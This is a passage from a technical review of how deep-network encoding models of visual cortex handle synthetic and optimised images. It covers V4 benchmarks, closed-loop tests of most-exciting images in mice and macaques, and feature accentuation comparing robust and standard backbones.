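Adversarial training improved scores on synthetic images. Twelve of the 38 backbones had undergone it, including the five with the highest scores. Prince and colleagues likewise found that an encoder with such a backbone controlled face-responsive neurons better. But scores peaked when the changes used in training were of intermediate size, and a network's accuracy under attack did not correlate significantly with its score on synthetic images. Predictions improved a great deal at some sites and very little at others. All twelve networks share the ResNet50 architecture, so the benefit may not carry over to other architectures.

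Ren and Bashivan tested how well 33 of the networks recognised ordinary photographs, sketches, paintings and other renditions, deliberately difficult photographs, and photographs degraded by noise, blur or weather. None of these recognition scores correlated significantly with how well the network predicted V4 responses to natural or synthetic images. Networks trained on 400 million captioned images or 3.5 billion Instagram photographs predicted V4 worse than those trained on ImageNet's roughly one million labelled photographs. Deeper and wider networks generally did somewhat better. Momentum Contrast, a method of training without labels, improved predictions for synthetic images but not for natural ones, so a test on natural images alone would have missed the advantage.

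The choice of layer has the same problem. Researchers normally take features from the layer that best predicts responses to natural images, but at many sites nearly every layer, including the first, predicted these about equally well. Later layers often predicted responses to synthetic images much better than earlier ones did. In ResNet50, the best layer for synthetic images was on average 1.29 layers later than the best for natural ones. Choosing a separate layer for each site, instead of one for the whole of V4, raised the score on natural images from 0.768 to 0.780. It made no significant difference on synthetic images (0.479 against 0.487), though a few sites gained as much as 0.4. If simple and complex features predict responses to natural images equally well, accuracy on those images can't show which kind the neuron uses.

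Averaging the predictions of several encoders is a common way to reduce individual errors. For each site, Ren and Bashivan combined predictions from the five best layers of each of the five best networks. The combined score beat the best single encoder by 3.3 per cent on natural images but by only 1.6 per cent on synthetic ones. Averaging 25 predictions would have cancelled most of the errors if they were independent, so the small gain suggests that the encoders largely make the same errors. The encoders also tended to score poorly on the same sites. They agreed much less on individual images, and encoders of the same site with almost identical scores could give very different predictions for the same image.

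### Synthetic images in the scanner

Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on people in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*. Their eight volunteers had already taken part in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a widely used collection of fMRI responses to tens of thousands of photographs. In one further session, each volunteer saw 284 new images, including noise, single words, spiral gratings and photographed scenes turned upside down or reduced to line drawings. No search produced these images, so they were not selected to exploit any encoder's errors. They test how well encoders predict responses to unfamiliar images, which is easier than predicting responses to images chosen for an extreme prediction.

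The encoders learned from 9,000 photographs per person. They were scored on the share of explainable variance they predicted, calculated as the squared correlation as a percentage of the noise ceiling. Scores were clearly lower on the synthetic images than on held-out photographs, in both early and higher visual areas. In visual cortex, the synthetic images accounted for roughly 36 to 80 per cent of the variance in single responses, against 20 to 60 per cent for the photographs, so noisy data did not cause the gap. The scanning schedule caused part of it, because the synthetic images came from different sessions than the training photographs. When Gifford and colleagues also took the test photographs from different sessions than the training photographs, the score on photographs fell by 6.5 percentage points. The score on synthetic images barely changed, and a gap remained.

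The score varied widely with the type of image. It averaged 40 per cent for the altered scenes, about the same as for ordinary photographs, and 13 per cent for the spiral gratings. These scores were calculated within each type, which avoids the pooling problem, but the range problem could still affect them. The 112 gratings were all at full contrast and may have evoked a narrower range of responses than the twelve altered scenes, which would lower their score. Scores also tended to be lower for types of image whose brain responses were further from the responses to photographs (rank correlation −0.36).

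Correlation ignores scale, which is also an advantage in this experiment. The synthetic images stayed on the screen for two seconds and the photographs for three, and longer showings usually produce larger fMRI responses. A slope below 1 could therefore have come from the timing rather than the encoders. Gifford and colleagues used correlation partly for this reason.

The choice of backbone affected prediction accuracy more for synthetic images than for photographs. On photographs, encoders based on AlexNet did better in early visual areas than those based on a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, and worse in higher areas, with differences of at most 10 percentage points. On synthetic images, the transformer did better in all areas, by up to 25 points. Gifford and colleagues also compared ResNet50 with a version trained by Momentum Contrast. On photographs, ResNet50 did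 better in higher areas and the Momentum Contrast version in early ones, by at most 5 points. On synthetic images, the Momentum Contrast version did better in all areas, by up to 10 points, in line with the V4 results. The researchers suggest this is because Momentum Contrast training includes greyscale and blurred pictures, which look more like their synthetic images.

Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, found a related difference between synthetic images and photographs across 70 networks. In higher visual areas, networks that resembled the brain more closely on synthetic images also recognised unusual images better than their ordinary accuracy would predict. Resemblance measured with photographs did not show this link. Ren and Bashivan found no such link in V4, but they compared regression scores,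 instead of overall similarity, with raw recognition scores, which mix robustness with overall accuracy.

Ruolin Wang, Mayukh Deb and colleagues presented another large comparison of encoders, called Cortex, in May 2026 at the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* session. They tested 126 encoders of three areas of human visual cortex, which respond most to faces, places and bodies respectively, on eight fMRI datasets and 20 published experiments. They did not refit the encoders to the new data. Encoders fitted to large and varied sets of photographs, such as the Natural Scenes Dataset, generalised better to other datasets than those fitted to smaller sets, but they did not predict responses to synthetic images or video. Accurate encoders also often failed to reproduce earlier experimental findings. One encoder that regularly ranked near the top for prediction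 accuracy reproduced none of the results specific to the body area. The abstract gives no scores for synthetic images. These areas may also respond only weakly to simple patterns, which would leave little variation to predict.

### Wrong features or too few kinds of image

An encoder that fails on synthetic images may lack features that the neuron uses, or it may have those features but have learned the wrong weights because its training images were too similar. Researchers can test between these explanations by adding synthetic images to the training set and refitting the weights. If only the weights were wrong, one new set should predict responses to both the original and the synthetic images well, whereas no set will if features are missing.

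*Stimulus Domain Transfer in Recurrent Models for Large Scale Cortical Population Prediction* (Sinz, 2018) describes such a test in mouse visual cortex. A network trained on natural films gave good predictions for both films and artificial noise once its final layer alone was refitted. Its features were therefore good enough for both, and the earlier errors came from the final layer's weights. Features learned from noise could not support good predictions for films. For macaque V4, the equivalent test would be to fit one readout to the natural and optimised images together. If it predicted responses to each kind of image as well as a readout fitted to that kind alone, that would point to narrow training. If it did much worse, that would point to missing features.

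Fitting an encoder to a narrow range of images can make its predictions worse even for ordinary photographs. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, used responses to 8,233 natural images, mostly from macaque IT. They ranked the images by a simple property such as contrast, hue or saturation, kept the top quarter out of training, and tested encoders on it. The squared correlation was between 20 and 66 per cent of its value on a random quarter of the images. The fall in Ren and Bashivan's average score works out at 39 per cent on the same scale, so withholding the most saturated photographs can reduce accuracy as much as moving to optimised images. The backbones had been trained on photographs of every colour and contrast, and only the readout had missed part of the range. Accuracy also tended to be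 lower the further the test images lay from their nearest training images (rank correlation −0.45).

The noise correction in these scores is unusually large. Madan and colleagues divide the squared correlation by the square of the reliability, so by their formula a perfect encoder of a neuron with a reliability of 0.49 would score about 2 instead of 1. This has little effect on the comparison between two sets of images if the neuron is about equally reliable on both, but the scores can't be compared directly with those of Gifford and colleagues.

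Some gaps in the training images have little effect on accuracy. Piskovskyi, Chimisso and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability analysis of deep learning predictions of human brain responses*, removed every photograph of cats from the training set of an fMRI encoder. Its average error on cats was within 0.003 of the error when some cats remained, and the results for dogs, telephones and televisions were similar. Other animals and devices stayed in the set, so the encoder could presumably learn the relevant weights from those. A missing type of object may do little harm if its visual features appear in other images, but a missing range of saturation forces the encoder to extrapolate.

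More recordings of natural scenes can also narrow the gap. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained the shared part of a network on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos, from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze that part and fitted the rest to new mice, again using only natural videos. With 16 minutes of data per mouse, the encoders predicted responses to drifting striped patches with a median correlation above 0.55, as a fraction of the noise ceiling. Encoders trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour of data to do as well. The advantage also held for flashing dots, moving dots and patterned noise, none of which had appeared in training. These results are compatible with Ren and Bashivan's finding that billions of extra photographs did not help, because those photographs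 came without neural responses.

These results make narrow training a likely cause of much of the failure on simple patterns. They are weaker evidence about optimised images, where the V4 encoders seemed to share their failures. The advantage of some backbones over others is also ambiguous. A better backbone may contain features that a worse one lacks, or its versions of the same features may vary more across photographs, which would let regression estimate their weights more accurately.

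Someone trying to improve an encoder needs to know whether its errors come from wrong weights or missing features, in order to choose between collecting more varied recordings and finding a new backbone. The distinction matters much less for interpreting an optimised image, since either fault can produce an artefact.

An encoder that predicts responses to stored synthetic images well may still fail on images from its own search, as the shading-and-grain encoder did. The V4 images came from searches on encoders built on AlexNet, so they test a new encoder on images for which those earlier encoders predicted extreme responses. The new encoder will predict extreme responses to different images, which no stored set is likely to contain.

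## Recordings that show each neuron its own optimised image

Walker and Sinz called their experiment in mice an "inception loop". They recorded from neurons, trained an encoder on the recordings, used the encoder to optimise images, and then tested those images on the same neurons.

### From the first day to the second

The mice were awake, with their heads held still above a treadmill. Their neurons carried a protein that glows when the cell is active, and the microscope scanned ten planes of tissue about eight times a second. A neuron's response to each photograph was its activity between 50 and 550 milliseconds after the photograph appeared.

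Mice move their eyes freely, so one part of the encoder shifted all the receptive fields (the regions of the screen the neurons respond to) according to pupil position. Their brain state also changes as they run or rest, so another part scaled each neuron's response according to running speed and pupil size. The group trained four copies of the encoder overnight from different random weights and averaged their gradients during the search, which removed some of the fine noise that a single copy would have added to the images.

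To find the same neurons on later days, the group took a three-dimensional scan of the tissue, aligned each day's recording with it and paired each cell with the nearest one from the other day. They checked the pairs by comparing the cells' responses to the same repeated photographs. Pairing mistakes would probably make the test harder to pass, because there is no particular reason to expect the wrong neuron to respond to the image.

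### What each comparison rules out

Optimised images often have sharp, high-contrast features, which might excite almost any neuron in V1. The group could easily check this because the microscope recorded all the chosen neurons at once, capturing each neuron's responses to its own MEI and to 149 made for others. They arranged the responses in a confusion matrix, a grid with a row for each neuron and a column for each image. The strongest responses lay along the diagonal, which held each neuron's response to its own MEI, and most other images left the neuron near its baseline.

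The encoder's predicted responses to the MEIs correlated with the measured responses at 0.68 on average, across 750 neurons from five mice. The group calculated this from single presentations of each image, so noise lowers the correlation. But only one of the 150 images used for each neuron was that neuron's own MEI, and correlation doesn't test whether the predicted responses are the right size. The result is better evidence that the encoder can predict which MEIs excite a neuron than that any of them is the image that excites it most.

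The group also compared each MEI with four other images made or chosen for the same neuron:

| Rival image | Neurons tested | Stronger response to MEI | Significantly stronger to MEI | Significantly stronger to rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best masked natural patch | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Full photograph containing that patch | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

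The linear receptive field is the pattern that would excite the neuron most if the neuron only added up the brightness of each pixel, multiplied by a weight. To find it, the group removed the nonlinear steps from the encoder's first stage, retrained it and ran the same search. If the MEIs had excited the neuron no more than this pattern did, their complex features would have been unnecessary.

MEIs might have driven the neurons more strongly than the linear fields because they were cleaner estimates of the same linear pattern. To test this, the group scored 100 photographs by how well they matched each image. The scores from the linear field followed the neurons' responses more closely, even though the MEI was the stronger stimulus. This is what one would expect if the MEI engages nonlinear processing in the neuron.

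A linear field estimated from noisy data can also be ragged, which might make it a less effective stimulus. A Gabor pattern, the small patch of blurred stripes that textbooks associate with V1, is smooth. For each neuron, the group searched a grid of positions, sizes, orientations, stripe widths and phases for the Gabor with the highest predicted response. A Gabor is also the best stimulus for an energy model, the standard account of V1 cells that respond to stripes regardless of exactly where the light and dark bars fall. The MEIs clearly outperformed the Gabors as well as the linear fields, which is evidence against both the linear and energy models for these neurons.

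Comparing MEIs with natural patches tests whether building an image can excite a neuron more than choosing an existing one. The MEIs usually drew the stronger response, but not for every neuron. If there were no real differences, a test at the 5 per cent level would still find a stronger response to the rival image in about 2.5 per cent of neurons by chance, which is 19 of the 750 tested with linear fields and 4 of the 150 tested with natural patches. The count for linear fields was below that level. The count for natural patches was 11, so a few neurons probably did respond more to a photograph than to their MEI.

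### The neurons and the rivals

The group preferred neurons that the full encoder predicted much better than the linear one, and this favoured the MEIs in some of these comparisons. Such neurons are the most likely to respond more to an MEI than to a linear field, so the 569 wins out of 750 probably overstate the share in V1 as a whole. The selection did not guarantee the result, though, because the group chose the neurons from the first day's recordings and tested them on later days. The comparisons with Gabor and natural images came from a single mouse.

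An MEI that drives a neuron more strongly than four other images is not necessarily the best possible image. Walker's group used the same encoder to make the MEI and to choose the Gabor and the photograph, so a feature that the encoder does not capture may be missing from all three. The group ran the loop only once, and suggested that further rounds could test images close to each MEI.

### How to choose a photograph for comparison

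Comparisons with natural images depend heavily on how many photographs the researchers search. Walker's group predicted each neuron's response to 5,000 photographs that they had not used before. On average, about 80 photographs (1.6 per cent) had a predicted response above half that of the MEI, and about 2 (0.04 per cent) were above three-quarters. If the share kept falling at that rate, 40-fold for each quarter of the MEI's response, the best of 5,000 photographs would reach about 80 per cent of the MEI's predicted response, and about one photograph in 100,000 would equal it.

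A much larger search in other mice fits this estimate. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used their own encoders to screen 41 million pieces of photographs. They found that 0.006 per cent had a predicted response of at least 85 per cent of the MEI's, compared with 0.009 per cent from the extrapolation. At their rate, a pool of 5,000 would contain an average of 0.3 such images per neuron, and a pool of 500,000 would contain 30. The number varied widely between neurons, and only 37 per cent of them had more than 20 such images among the 41 million.

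Optimised images can have almost no advantage over the best photographs from a large enough pool. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) searched 500,000 photographs for the ones that their encoders of macaque V4 ranked highest. These photographs drove the neurons to about 2.4 times their average response to random photographs, and optimised images drove them to about 2.5 times. The encoders had predicted a larger advantage for the optimised images, so whatever raised their predictions above those for the best photographs had little effect on the neurons. Cowley and colleagues concluded that their encoders were overconfident about images unlike photographs, and that researchers shouldn't rule out a large search of natural images.

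The encoder's errors also affect the choice of photograph. If it ranks photographs wrongly, researchers will not show the one that excites the neuron most, and the comparison will favour the MEI. Showing several of the top-ranked photographs reduces this problem.

Researchers usually match the contrast of the two images so that higher contrast alone can't explain a stronger response to the MEI. They usually measure contrast as the standard deviation of pixel brightness, but two images with the same standard deviation can distribute their contrast differently. A search can concentrate contrast where the neuron is most sensitive, whereas a photograph has contrast wherever its objects are. An optimised image can therefore drive the neuron more strongly even if the neuron doesn't prefer the particular shapes in it.

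Masking has a similar effect. Walker's group masked each photograph to show only the region that mattered in the neuron's MEI. They found this region by shrinking a mask until the predicted response to the MEI fell below 90 per cent of its original value. The mask therefore suits the MEI better than any photograph. MEIs also tend to fade towards the edge of the mask, while a masked photograph can still have strong contrast there. Ding and colleagues trimmed their masks further to reduce this difference.

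Without a mask, the rest of the photograph can weaken or strengthen the response. In the mouse experiment, MEIs outperformed full photographs less often than they outperformed masked patches, but more of the differences were significant with full photographs. That could happen if the surroundings strengthened some neurons' responses and weakened others', although the group recorded the two comparisons in separate sessions. The full photograph was also the one that contained the best patch, and a different photograph might have drawn a stronger response when shown whole.

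### Single neurons in macaque V4

Willeke and colleagues, in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, adapted the loop for electrodes. They recorded more than 1,200 neurons in two monkeys, using thin probes with 32 recording contacts along their length. Earlier V4 experiments had optimised images for recording sites that may each have picked up several neurons, so a complicated optimised image could have been a mixture of several simple preferences. Isolating single neurons removes most of that doubt.

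The group removed the probes at the end of each session, so they had to record responses, fit encoders and test the optimised images in one day. They showed the monkey about 9,000 greyscale photographs for 120 milliseconds each, then kept recording while they separated the signals of individual neurons and fitted encoders, which took about two minutes per encoder. For each of the six best-predicted neurons, they showed an MEI and the seven masked photographs that the encoder ranked highest from a fresh pool of 5,000. Afterwards they used the neurons' spike shapes and responses to a repeated set of photographs to check that they had recorded the same neurons throughout. Of the 82 neurons that passed the spike-shape check, 55 also passed the response check, all from one monkey.

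These neurons responded more to their own MEIs than to the matched photographs or to MEIs made for other neurons. The encoders also predicted responses in the test session as well as they predicted responses to ordinary photographs, with an average correlation of 0.61 for both. Ren and Bashivan, by contrast, found a large drop with stored V4 recordings. However, seven-eighths of the test-session images behind the 0.61 score were photographs. The set also mixed each neuron's own MEIs, which usually excited it, with other neurons' MEIs, which usually didn't, and such pooling can raise a correlation.

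In reviews published with the study, both *eLife* reviewers objected that it used only one type of backbone, an adversarially trained ResNet50, so the MEIs might reflect the network's design and training photographs as much as V4. They were also wary of the finding that V4 neurons fall into groups resembling the units of image classifiers, and one asked whether this result simply reflected what ResNet had already learned.

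Testing the images in the animal answers part of this objection. An image that reflected only the backbone's biases should not excite a particular V4 neuron more than well-chosen photographs do. But an image can succeed because of one real feature and still contain others that come from the backbone. If a neuron responds to a curve and the backbone adds fur around it, the MEI could still excite the neuron more than every photograph in the comparison. Repeating the search with a different backbone, or removing the fur and recording again, would help to separate the features that drive the neuron from those the backbone added.

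One reviewer also pointed out that the researchers had tested few neurons in this way. The analysis of groups used MEIs for 889 neurons that the encoder predicted with a correlation above 0.3. The correlation averaged 0.43 over all recorded neurons, well below the 0.61 for the tested neurons. Because the test used the best-predicted neurons in each session, its success is weak evidence about the MEIs of the others.

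The other reviewer questioned the study's main anatomical claim, that neurons along the same probe tend to prefer similar features. Human observers correctly identified which of two sets of MEIs came from a single session for 73 per cent of sessions. The reviewer suggested that contacts on one probe might share electrical signals, for example through a common reference, which would make their neurons look more alike than they are. Showing the MEIs to the animal would not reveal this problem, because the same probe would add the same shared signal to the new recordings.

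### Twenty images for one neuron

A single MEI cannot show which of its details matter, just as the image of a dog's head hid an artificial unit's broader preference for fur. Ding and colleagues therefore searched for sets of 20 images per neuron in mouse V1, which they call varied exciting inputs (VEIs). The images in a set had to be as different from one another as possible while each kept at least 85 per cent of the MEI's predicted response. The search minimised

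$$L = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\left(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{MEI}}},\,0\right)-\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $x_i$, and $r_{\text{MEI}}$ is the predicted response to the MEI. The first term is a penalty that disappears once the predicted response to every image reaches 85 per cent of $r_{\text{MEI}}$. The second term rewards pixel-by-pixel distance between the two most similar images in the set. The group increased $\lambda$ as far as they could without any image falling below the 85 per cent limit.

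The first test of the method used simulated V1 cells with known preferences. It produced nearly identical striped images for cells that respond only when the stripes are in particular positions, and images with shifted stripes for cells that respond wherever the stripes fall.

They then showed the images to eight mice while recording from 500 neurons. On average, the VEIs produced 75 per cent of the response to the MEI, against the 85 per cent predicted. Some shortfall is to be expected, because the search can push the images furthest apart where the encoder's predictions are too high. When the group showed individual VEIs 20 times each, they estimated that a typical one produced 64 to 73 per cent of the response to the MEI. The predictions were somewhat too high, but most of the predicted response was real.

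To check whether the VEIs worked only because they resembled the MEI, the group made control images that were closer to the MEI than any of the VEIs, either by changing the MEI in random directions or by finding similar pieces of photographs. The randomly changed images produced 55 per cent of the response to the VEIs, and the pieces of photographs produced 63 per cent. The group also checked whether the VEIs differed only in details too fine for a mouse to see. They could tell which of two VEIs the mouse was viewing from the activity of the whole V1 population, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

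For many neurons, one part of the receptive field contained the same pattern in every VEI, while the other contained different pieces of a single texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They used this description to make images, keeping the fixed part of the MEI and filling the rest with random pieces of an optimised texture. These images produced 86 per cent of the response to the original VEIs, compared with only 31 per cent when texture filled the whole receptive field.

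An MEI that works shows that something in it excites the neuron, while testing a recipe also checks which parts of the image can change and which can't. Both the fixed and variable parts mattered, since removing the fixed pattern from the MEI reduced the response to 74 per cent and removing the variable part reduced it to 33 per cent. Replacing either part with unsuitable content also weakened the response. The group used the encoder to make the textures and find the border between the two parts, so the tests support the division but don't show that it is the best possible description.

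This study also addressed some objections to the earlier ones. In five of the mice, the group chose neurons at random from the 79 per cent in each scan that met modest standards for reliability and prediction, and the main results held. They repeated the search with different starting images, a different encoder design and a different method of synthesis, and got similar VEIs. These repeats used no new recordings, so they can't rule out a shared error. Models fitted to electrode recordings from other mice showed a similar two-part structure, so a microscope fault is an unlikely explanation.

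Other conclusions in the paper depend on the encoder alone. Ding and colleagues argue that the two-part structure helps mice detect object borders. They searched more than a million pieces of bird photographs for those with the highest predicted responses, and found that the border between bird and background in those pieces tended to match the border between the two parts of the receptive field. They then replaced the birds and backgrounds with striped patterns, and nearly all the neurons in the encoder preferred pieces that contained a border. They did not show these striped pictures to mice, and encoders can be much less accurate on striped patterns than on photographs.

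Sometimes researchers can't record from a neuron again. Ding and colleagues also studied a mouse whose brain other researchers had sliced and imaged with an electron microscope to map its connections. An existing encoder, trained on the films this mouse had watched, could still predict its responses. The group tested the approach on three living mice. They fitted one encoder to films, used its predictions for photographs to train a second encoder, and made images from the second. In those mice, the VEIs produced 80 per cent of the response to the MEI. This supports the method, but it can't confirm the images for any neuron in the mapped brain.

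### Recording and refitting in rounds

In most of these experiments, researchers fitted the encoder to photographs and tested it on optimised images only once. They can also add the new responses to the training data, refit the encoder and search again, which in principle corrects the errors that the search exploits. In the earlier example of fine grain, with a variance of 0.01, fitting to 1,000 photographs left a typical error of 0.32 in the feature's weight. Another 50 photographs would reduce the error only to 0.31, but 50 images with a grain value of 1, such as a faulty encoder might produce, would reduce it to 0.13.

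In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built their V4 encoder by alternating between recording and training. The 2023 preprint describes 44 sessions with three monkeys, with about 50 neurons and 2,000 images per session. For some sessions the group used active learning, choosing the images expected to improve the model most. They also used "gaudy" images, photographs with their colours pushed to extremes. Encoders trained partly on these images predicted V4 responses better than encoders trained on the same number of sessions with randomly chosen photographs.

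The full encoder explained about 60 per cent of the variance in V4 responses after correction for noise, against about 45 per cent for a standard encoder with a ResNet50 backbone. The improvement came partly from the chosen training images and partly from training on more sessions, averaging many networks and replacing the usual linear readout with a nonlinear one. Even with the chosen images, the encoders still overpredicted the advantage of optimised images over the best photographs. The group did not report how large this overprediction would have been without them.

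The predictions were good for images close to ordinary photographs. Cowley and colleagues altered a photograph's pixels by an average of at most 4 per cent of the full brightness range, once to raise the predicted response and once to lower it. The three versions looked much alike to a person, but the neurons' responses changed strongly in the predicted directions. A photograph can be changed this slightly in countless ways, so finding two changes with large and opposite effects is good evidence that the encoder had learned something real about the neuron.

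The group then compressed the encoder into a separate small network for each neuron. They used the large encoder to predict responses to 12 million photographs, trained a smaller network on those predictions and removed the filters that contributed least. The typical result had 164 filters and explained about 55 per cent of the variance, whereas a small network trained directly on the recordings explained only 11 per cent. In a model this small, researchers can trace how the preference arises. For one neuron that seemed to detect dots, the group worked out a sequence of simple steps that would produce the preference and proposed it as a hypothesis about the circuit in V4. An experiment could test those steps as well as the final image.

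Once an optimised image and its response have been used to refit the encoder, a good prediction for that image is no longer evidence that the encoder generalises. Each round therefore needs new images optimised with the refitted encoder, and at least some of the responses to them must be left out of the next fit.

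## Recordings that compare encoders by how well their images control neurons

If an optimised image excites a neuron more than the comparison photographs do, at least something in the image drives the neuron. But another encoder that predicts responses to photographs equally well might have produced a very different image. Researchers test this by fitting two or more encoders to the same neuron, making images with each, and measuring how well those images control the neuron's firing. These comparisons are the clearest evidence that an encoder can use spurious features and still predict responses to photographs well.

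### Feature accentuation

An image built from noise differs from a photograph in so many ways that a disappointing response is hard to explain. Feature accentuation starts from a photograph, called the seed, and changes it until the encoder's prediction reaches a chosen level $t$. A simple rule for each step is

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \varepsilon\,\big(t - \hat r(x_n)\big)\,\frac{\partial \hat r(x_n)}{\partial x_n}$$

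Each step changes the pixels to raise the prediction if it is below $t$ and to lower it if it is above, and the changes shrink as the prediction approaches $t$. Repeating this from the same seed with different targets gives a sweep, a series of images that differ only in what the encoder's gradient changed.

*Interpreting distributed population codes with feature-accentuated visual encoding models* applies the method to encoders of fMRI voxels. In everyday photographs of people, accentuation traced the activity of face-selective voxels to the people and the activity of scene-selective voxels to their surroundings. The result is sensible, but it describes only the encoders until someone measures the voxels' responses to the altered pictures.

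Prince and colleagues made those measurements in monkeys, in a test they call parametric control. They made 11 versions of each of ten seed photographs, each version with a different predicted level of firing, some above the response to the seed and some below. The next day they showed the images to the same monkey. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses across the 11 versions of a seed, averaged over the ten seeds.

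Scoring each seed separately avoids the pooling problem, because an encoder's score does not rise when it correctly predicts that one photograph excites the neuron more than another. The wide spread of targets also avoids the narrow range that can lower correlations on optimised images. Like any correlation, though, the score does not measure whether the predicted responses have the right scale.

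The test also involves more of the encoder than ordinary prediction does. Prediction only requires the encoder to output the right number for a given picture. Accentuation follows the gradient back through every layer of the backbone to the pixels, so the altered picture depends on how the network computes its features as well as on their values. Unlike a search through a generator, accentuation adds no outside preference for particular kinds of image.

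### Two encoders of the same neurons

Prince and colleagues recorded from face patches in macaque IT. They used responses to 800 photographs to fit two encoders to each recording site, one built on a standard ResNet-50 and the other on an adversarially trained, or robust, ResNet-50. At many sites, the two encoders predicted responses to held-out photographs almost equally well. The group then made a full set of sweeps with each encoder for the five most reliable sites in each monkey.

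| Monkey | Backbone | Average control correlation | Standard deviation across sites | Graded change relative to scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Robust | 0.855 | 0.055 | 1.65 |
| First | Standard | 0.470 | 0.116 | 0.53 |
| Second | Robust | 0.711 | 0.123 | 1.01 |
| Second | Standard | 0.308 | 0.189 | 0.32 |

The last column converts each correlation $r$ into $r/\sqrt{1-r^2}$. If measured responses follow a straight line plus random scatter, this is the size of the graded change in firing divided by the size of the scatter. By this rough measure, the robust encoder's images had about three times the effect of the standard encoder's in each monkey. Both encoders scored lower in the second monkey by about the same factor, which noisier recordings alone could explain.

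The standard encoder did have some control over the neurons. If firing were unrelated to the predictions, a site's average over ten seeds would usually fall within about 0.1 of zero. The encoder's images must therefore have changed something the neurons respond to, as well as many features that don't affect their firing.

The images may help explain why the standard encoder gave weaker control. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard encoder mostly altered fur-like texture, while the robust one strengthened connected outlines. This description comes from looking at the images. Altering only the hair or only the outline of a face by hand, then recording again, would test this explanation directly.

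Ten sites is a small sample, and the sites aren't independent, because neurons in a face patch tend to have similar preferences. But the gap between encoders was at least twice the larger standard deviation in each animal, so one or two unusual sites are unlikely to explain it. Choosing the most reliable sites shouldn't have favoured either encoder, because reliability depends only on how consistently a site responds to repeats. The size of the gap might differ at noisier sites or at sites outside the face patches.

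The number of training photographs may matter more. If noise in the fitted weights spoils the images, as in the regression account, the standard backbone might need more than 800 photographs to control these neurons as well as the robust one does. The robust backbone would then need fewer photographs, but the standard one could still control the neurons if given enough.

### Images on which two encoders disagree

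The same team made a second set of pictures, called controversial stimuli, by searching for images that raised one encoder's prediction as far as possible while lowering the other's. If each prediction is the sum of a part that the encoders share and a part of its own, the shared part cancels when the search maximises the difference, so the picture has to change in the features that only one encoder uses. Photographs isolate these features less well, because in most of them the two predictions rise and fall together.

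Researchers first used this idea to compare image classifiers with people. People shown small pictures that a robust and an ordinary network classified differently tended to agree with the robust one, as Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) recount in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review that connects such stimuli to Bayesian optimal experimental design, a method for choosing the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing hypotheses.

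In the monkeys, too, the robust encoder predicted the neurons' responses better than the standard encoder did. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that the neurons' firing rose for images with a high prediction from the robust encoder and a low one from the standard encoder, and fell for images with the opposite predictions. Prince and colleagues found that only the robust encoder's predictions correlated positively with the responses, and they replicated the result in the second monkey.

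These results are closer to one finding than to several, because the two encoders make opposing predictions for these pictures. If responses rise with one encoder's predictions, they will nearly always fall with the other's. The two kinds of picture also change the encoders' features in nearly opposite ways. Suppose that strengthening the features only the robust encoder uses adds 10 spikes per second, and strengthening those only the standard encoder uses adds 4. A picture that strengthens the first and weakens the second raises firing by 6, and the opposite picture lowers it by 6. The neurons would appear to follow the robust encoder completely, even though they also respond to some features that only the standard encoder uses.

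This is consistent with Wang's conclusion that the features unique to the standard encoder are "more spurious" and those unique to the robust encoder are better aligned with the brain. To show that the standard encoder's unique features have no effect at all, experimenters would need different images that raise the standard encoder's prediction while holding the robust encoder's constant.

In the talk, Wang first reduced the backbone's features by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which features vary most across images and usually drops the rest. Wang then fitted weights with both ridge regression and lasso, a method whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. All the resulting encoders predicted responses to held-out photographs with similar accuracy, yet the robust backbone still gave better control. Dropping the directions in which features varied least wasn't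 enough for the standard backbone to match it, although many of the remaining directions may still have had badly estimated weights.

### More backbones and more of the visual system

A comparison of two networks can't show that adversarial training caused the difference in their results, because any two networks differ in other ways. Prince and colleagues note that hundreds of models predict responses in high-level visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of one another, so a larger test could draw on many models.

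Wang reported such a comparison in November 2025, using ten backbones and recordings from V4, the neighbouring area V3 and the front part of IT in five macaques. The backbones included AlexNet, versions of ResNet and vision transformers, and some were adversarially trained. The procedure was the same, with ten seeds and 11 target levels per seed, the highest of which exceeded any response to a natural image.

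All the backbones except AlexNet predicted responses to held-out photographs about equally well, but they altered the seeds in very different ways. Images from the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer consistently changed firing as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some recording channels. These images looked more "shape-like", while those from the other backbones looked more "texture-like". Ren and Bashivan's V4 results had left open whether the benefit of adversarial training depends on one architecture. It doesn't seem to, since a vision transformer processes an image quite differently from a ResNet.

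The 0.8 figure is for the best channels, whereas the robust encoder in the first monkey of the earlier study averaged 0.855 over its five sites, so control may be weaker in a broader sample. The choice of layer could also explain part of the difference between backbones. Wang chose each layer by its accuracy on photographs, but Ren and Bashivan's results on synthetic images suggest that a standard backbone might control neurons better from a later layer.

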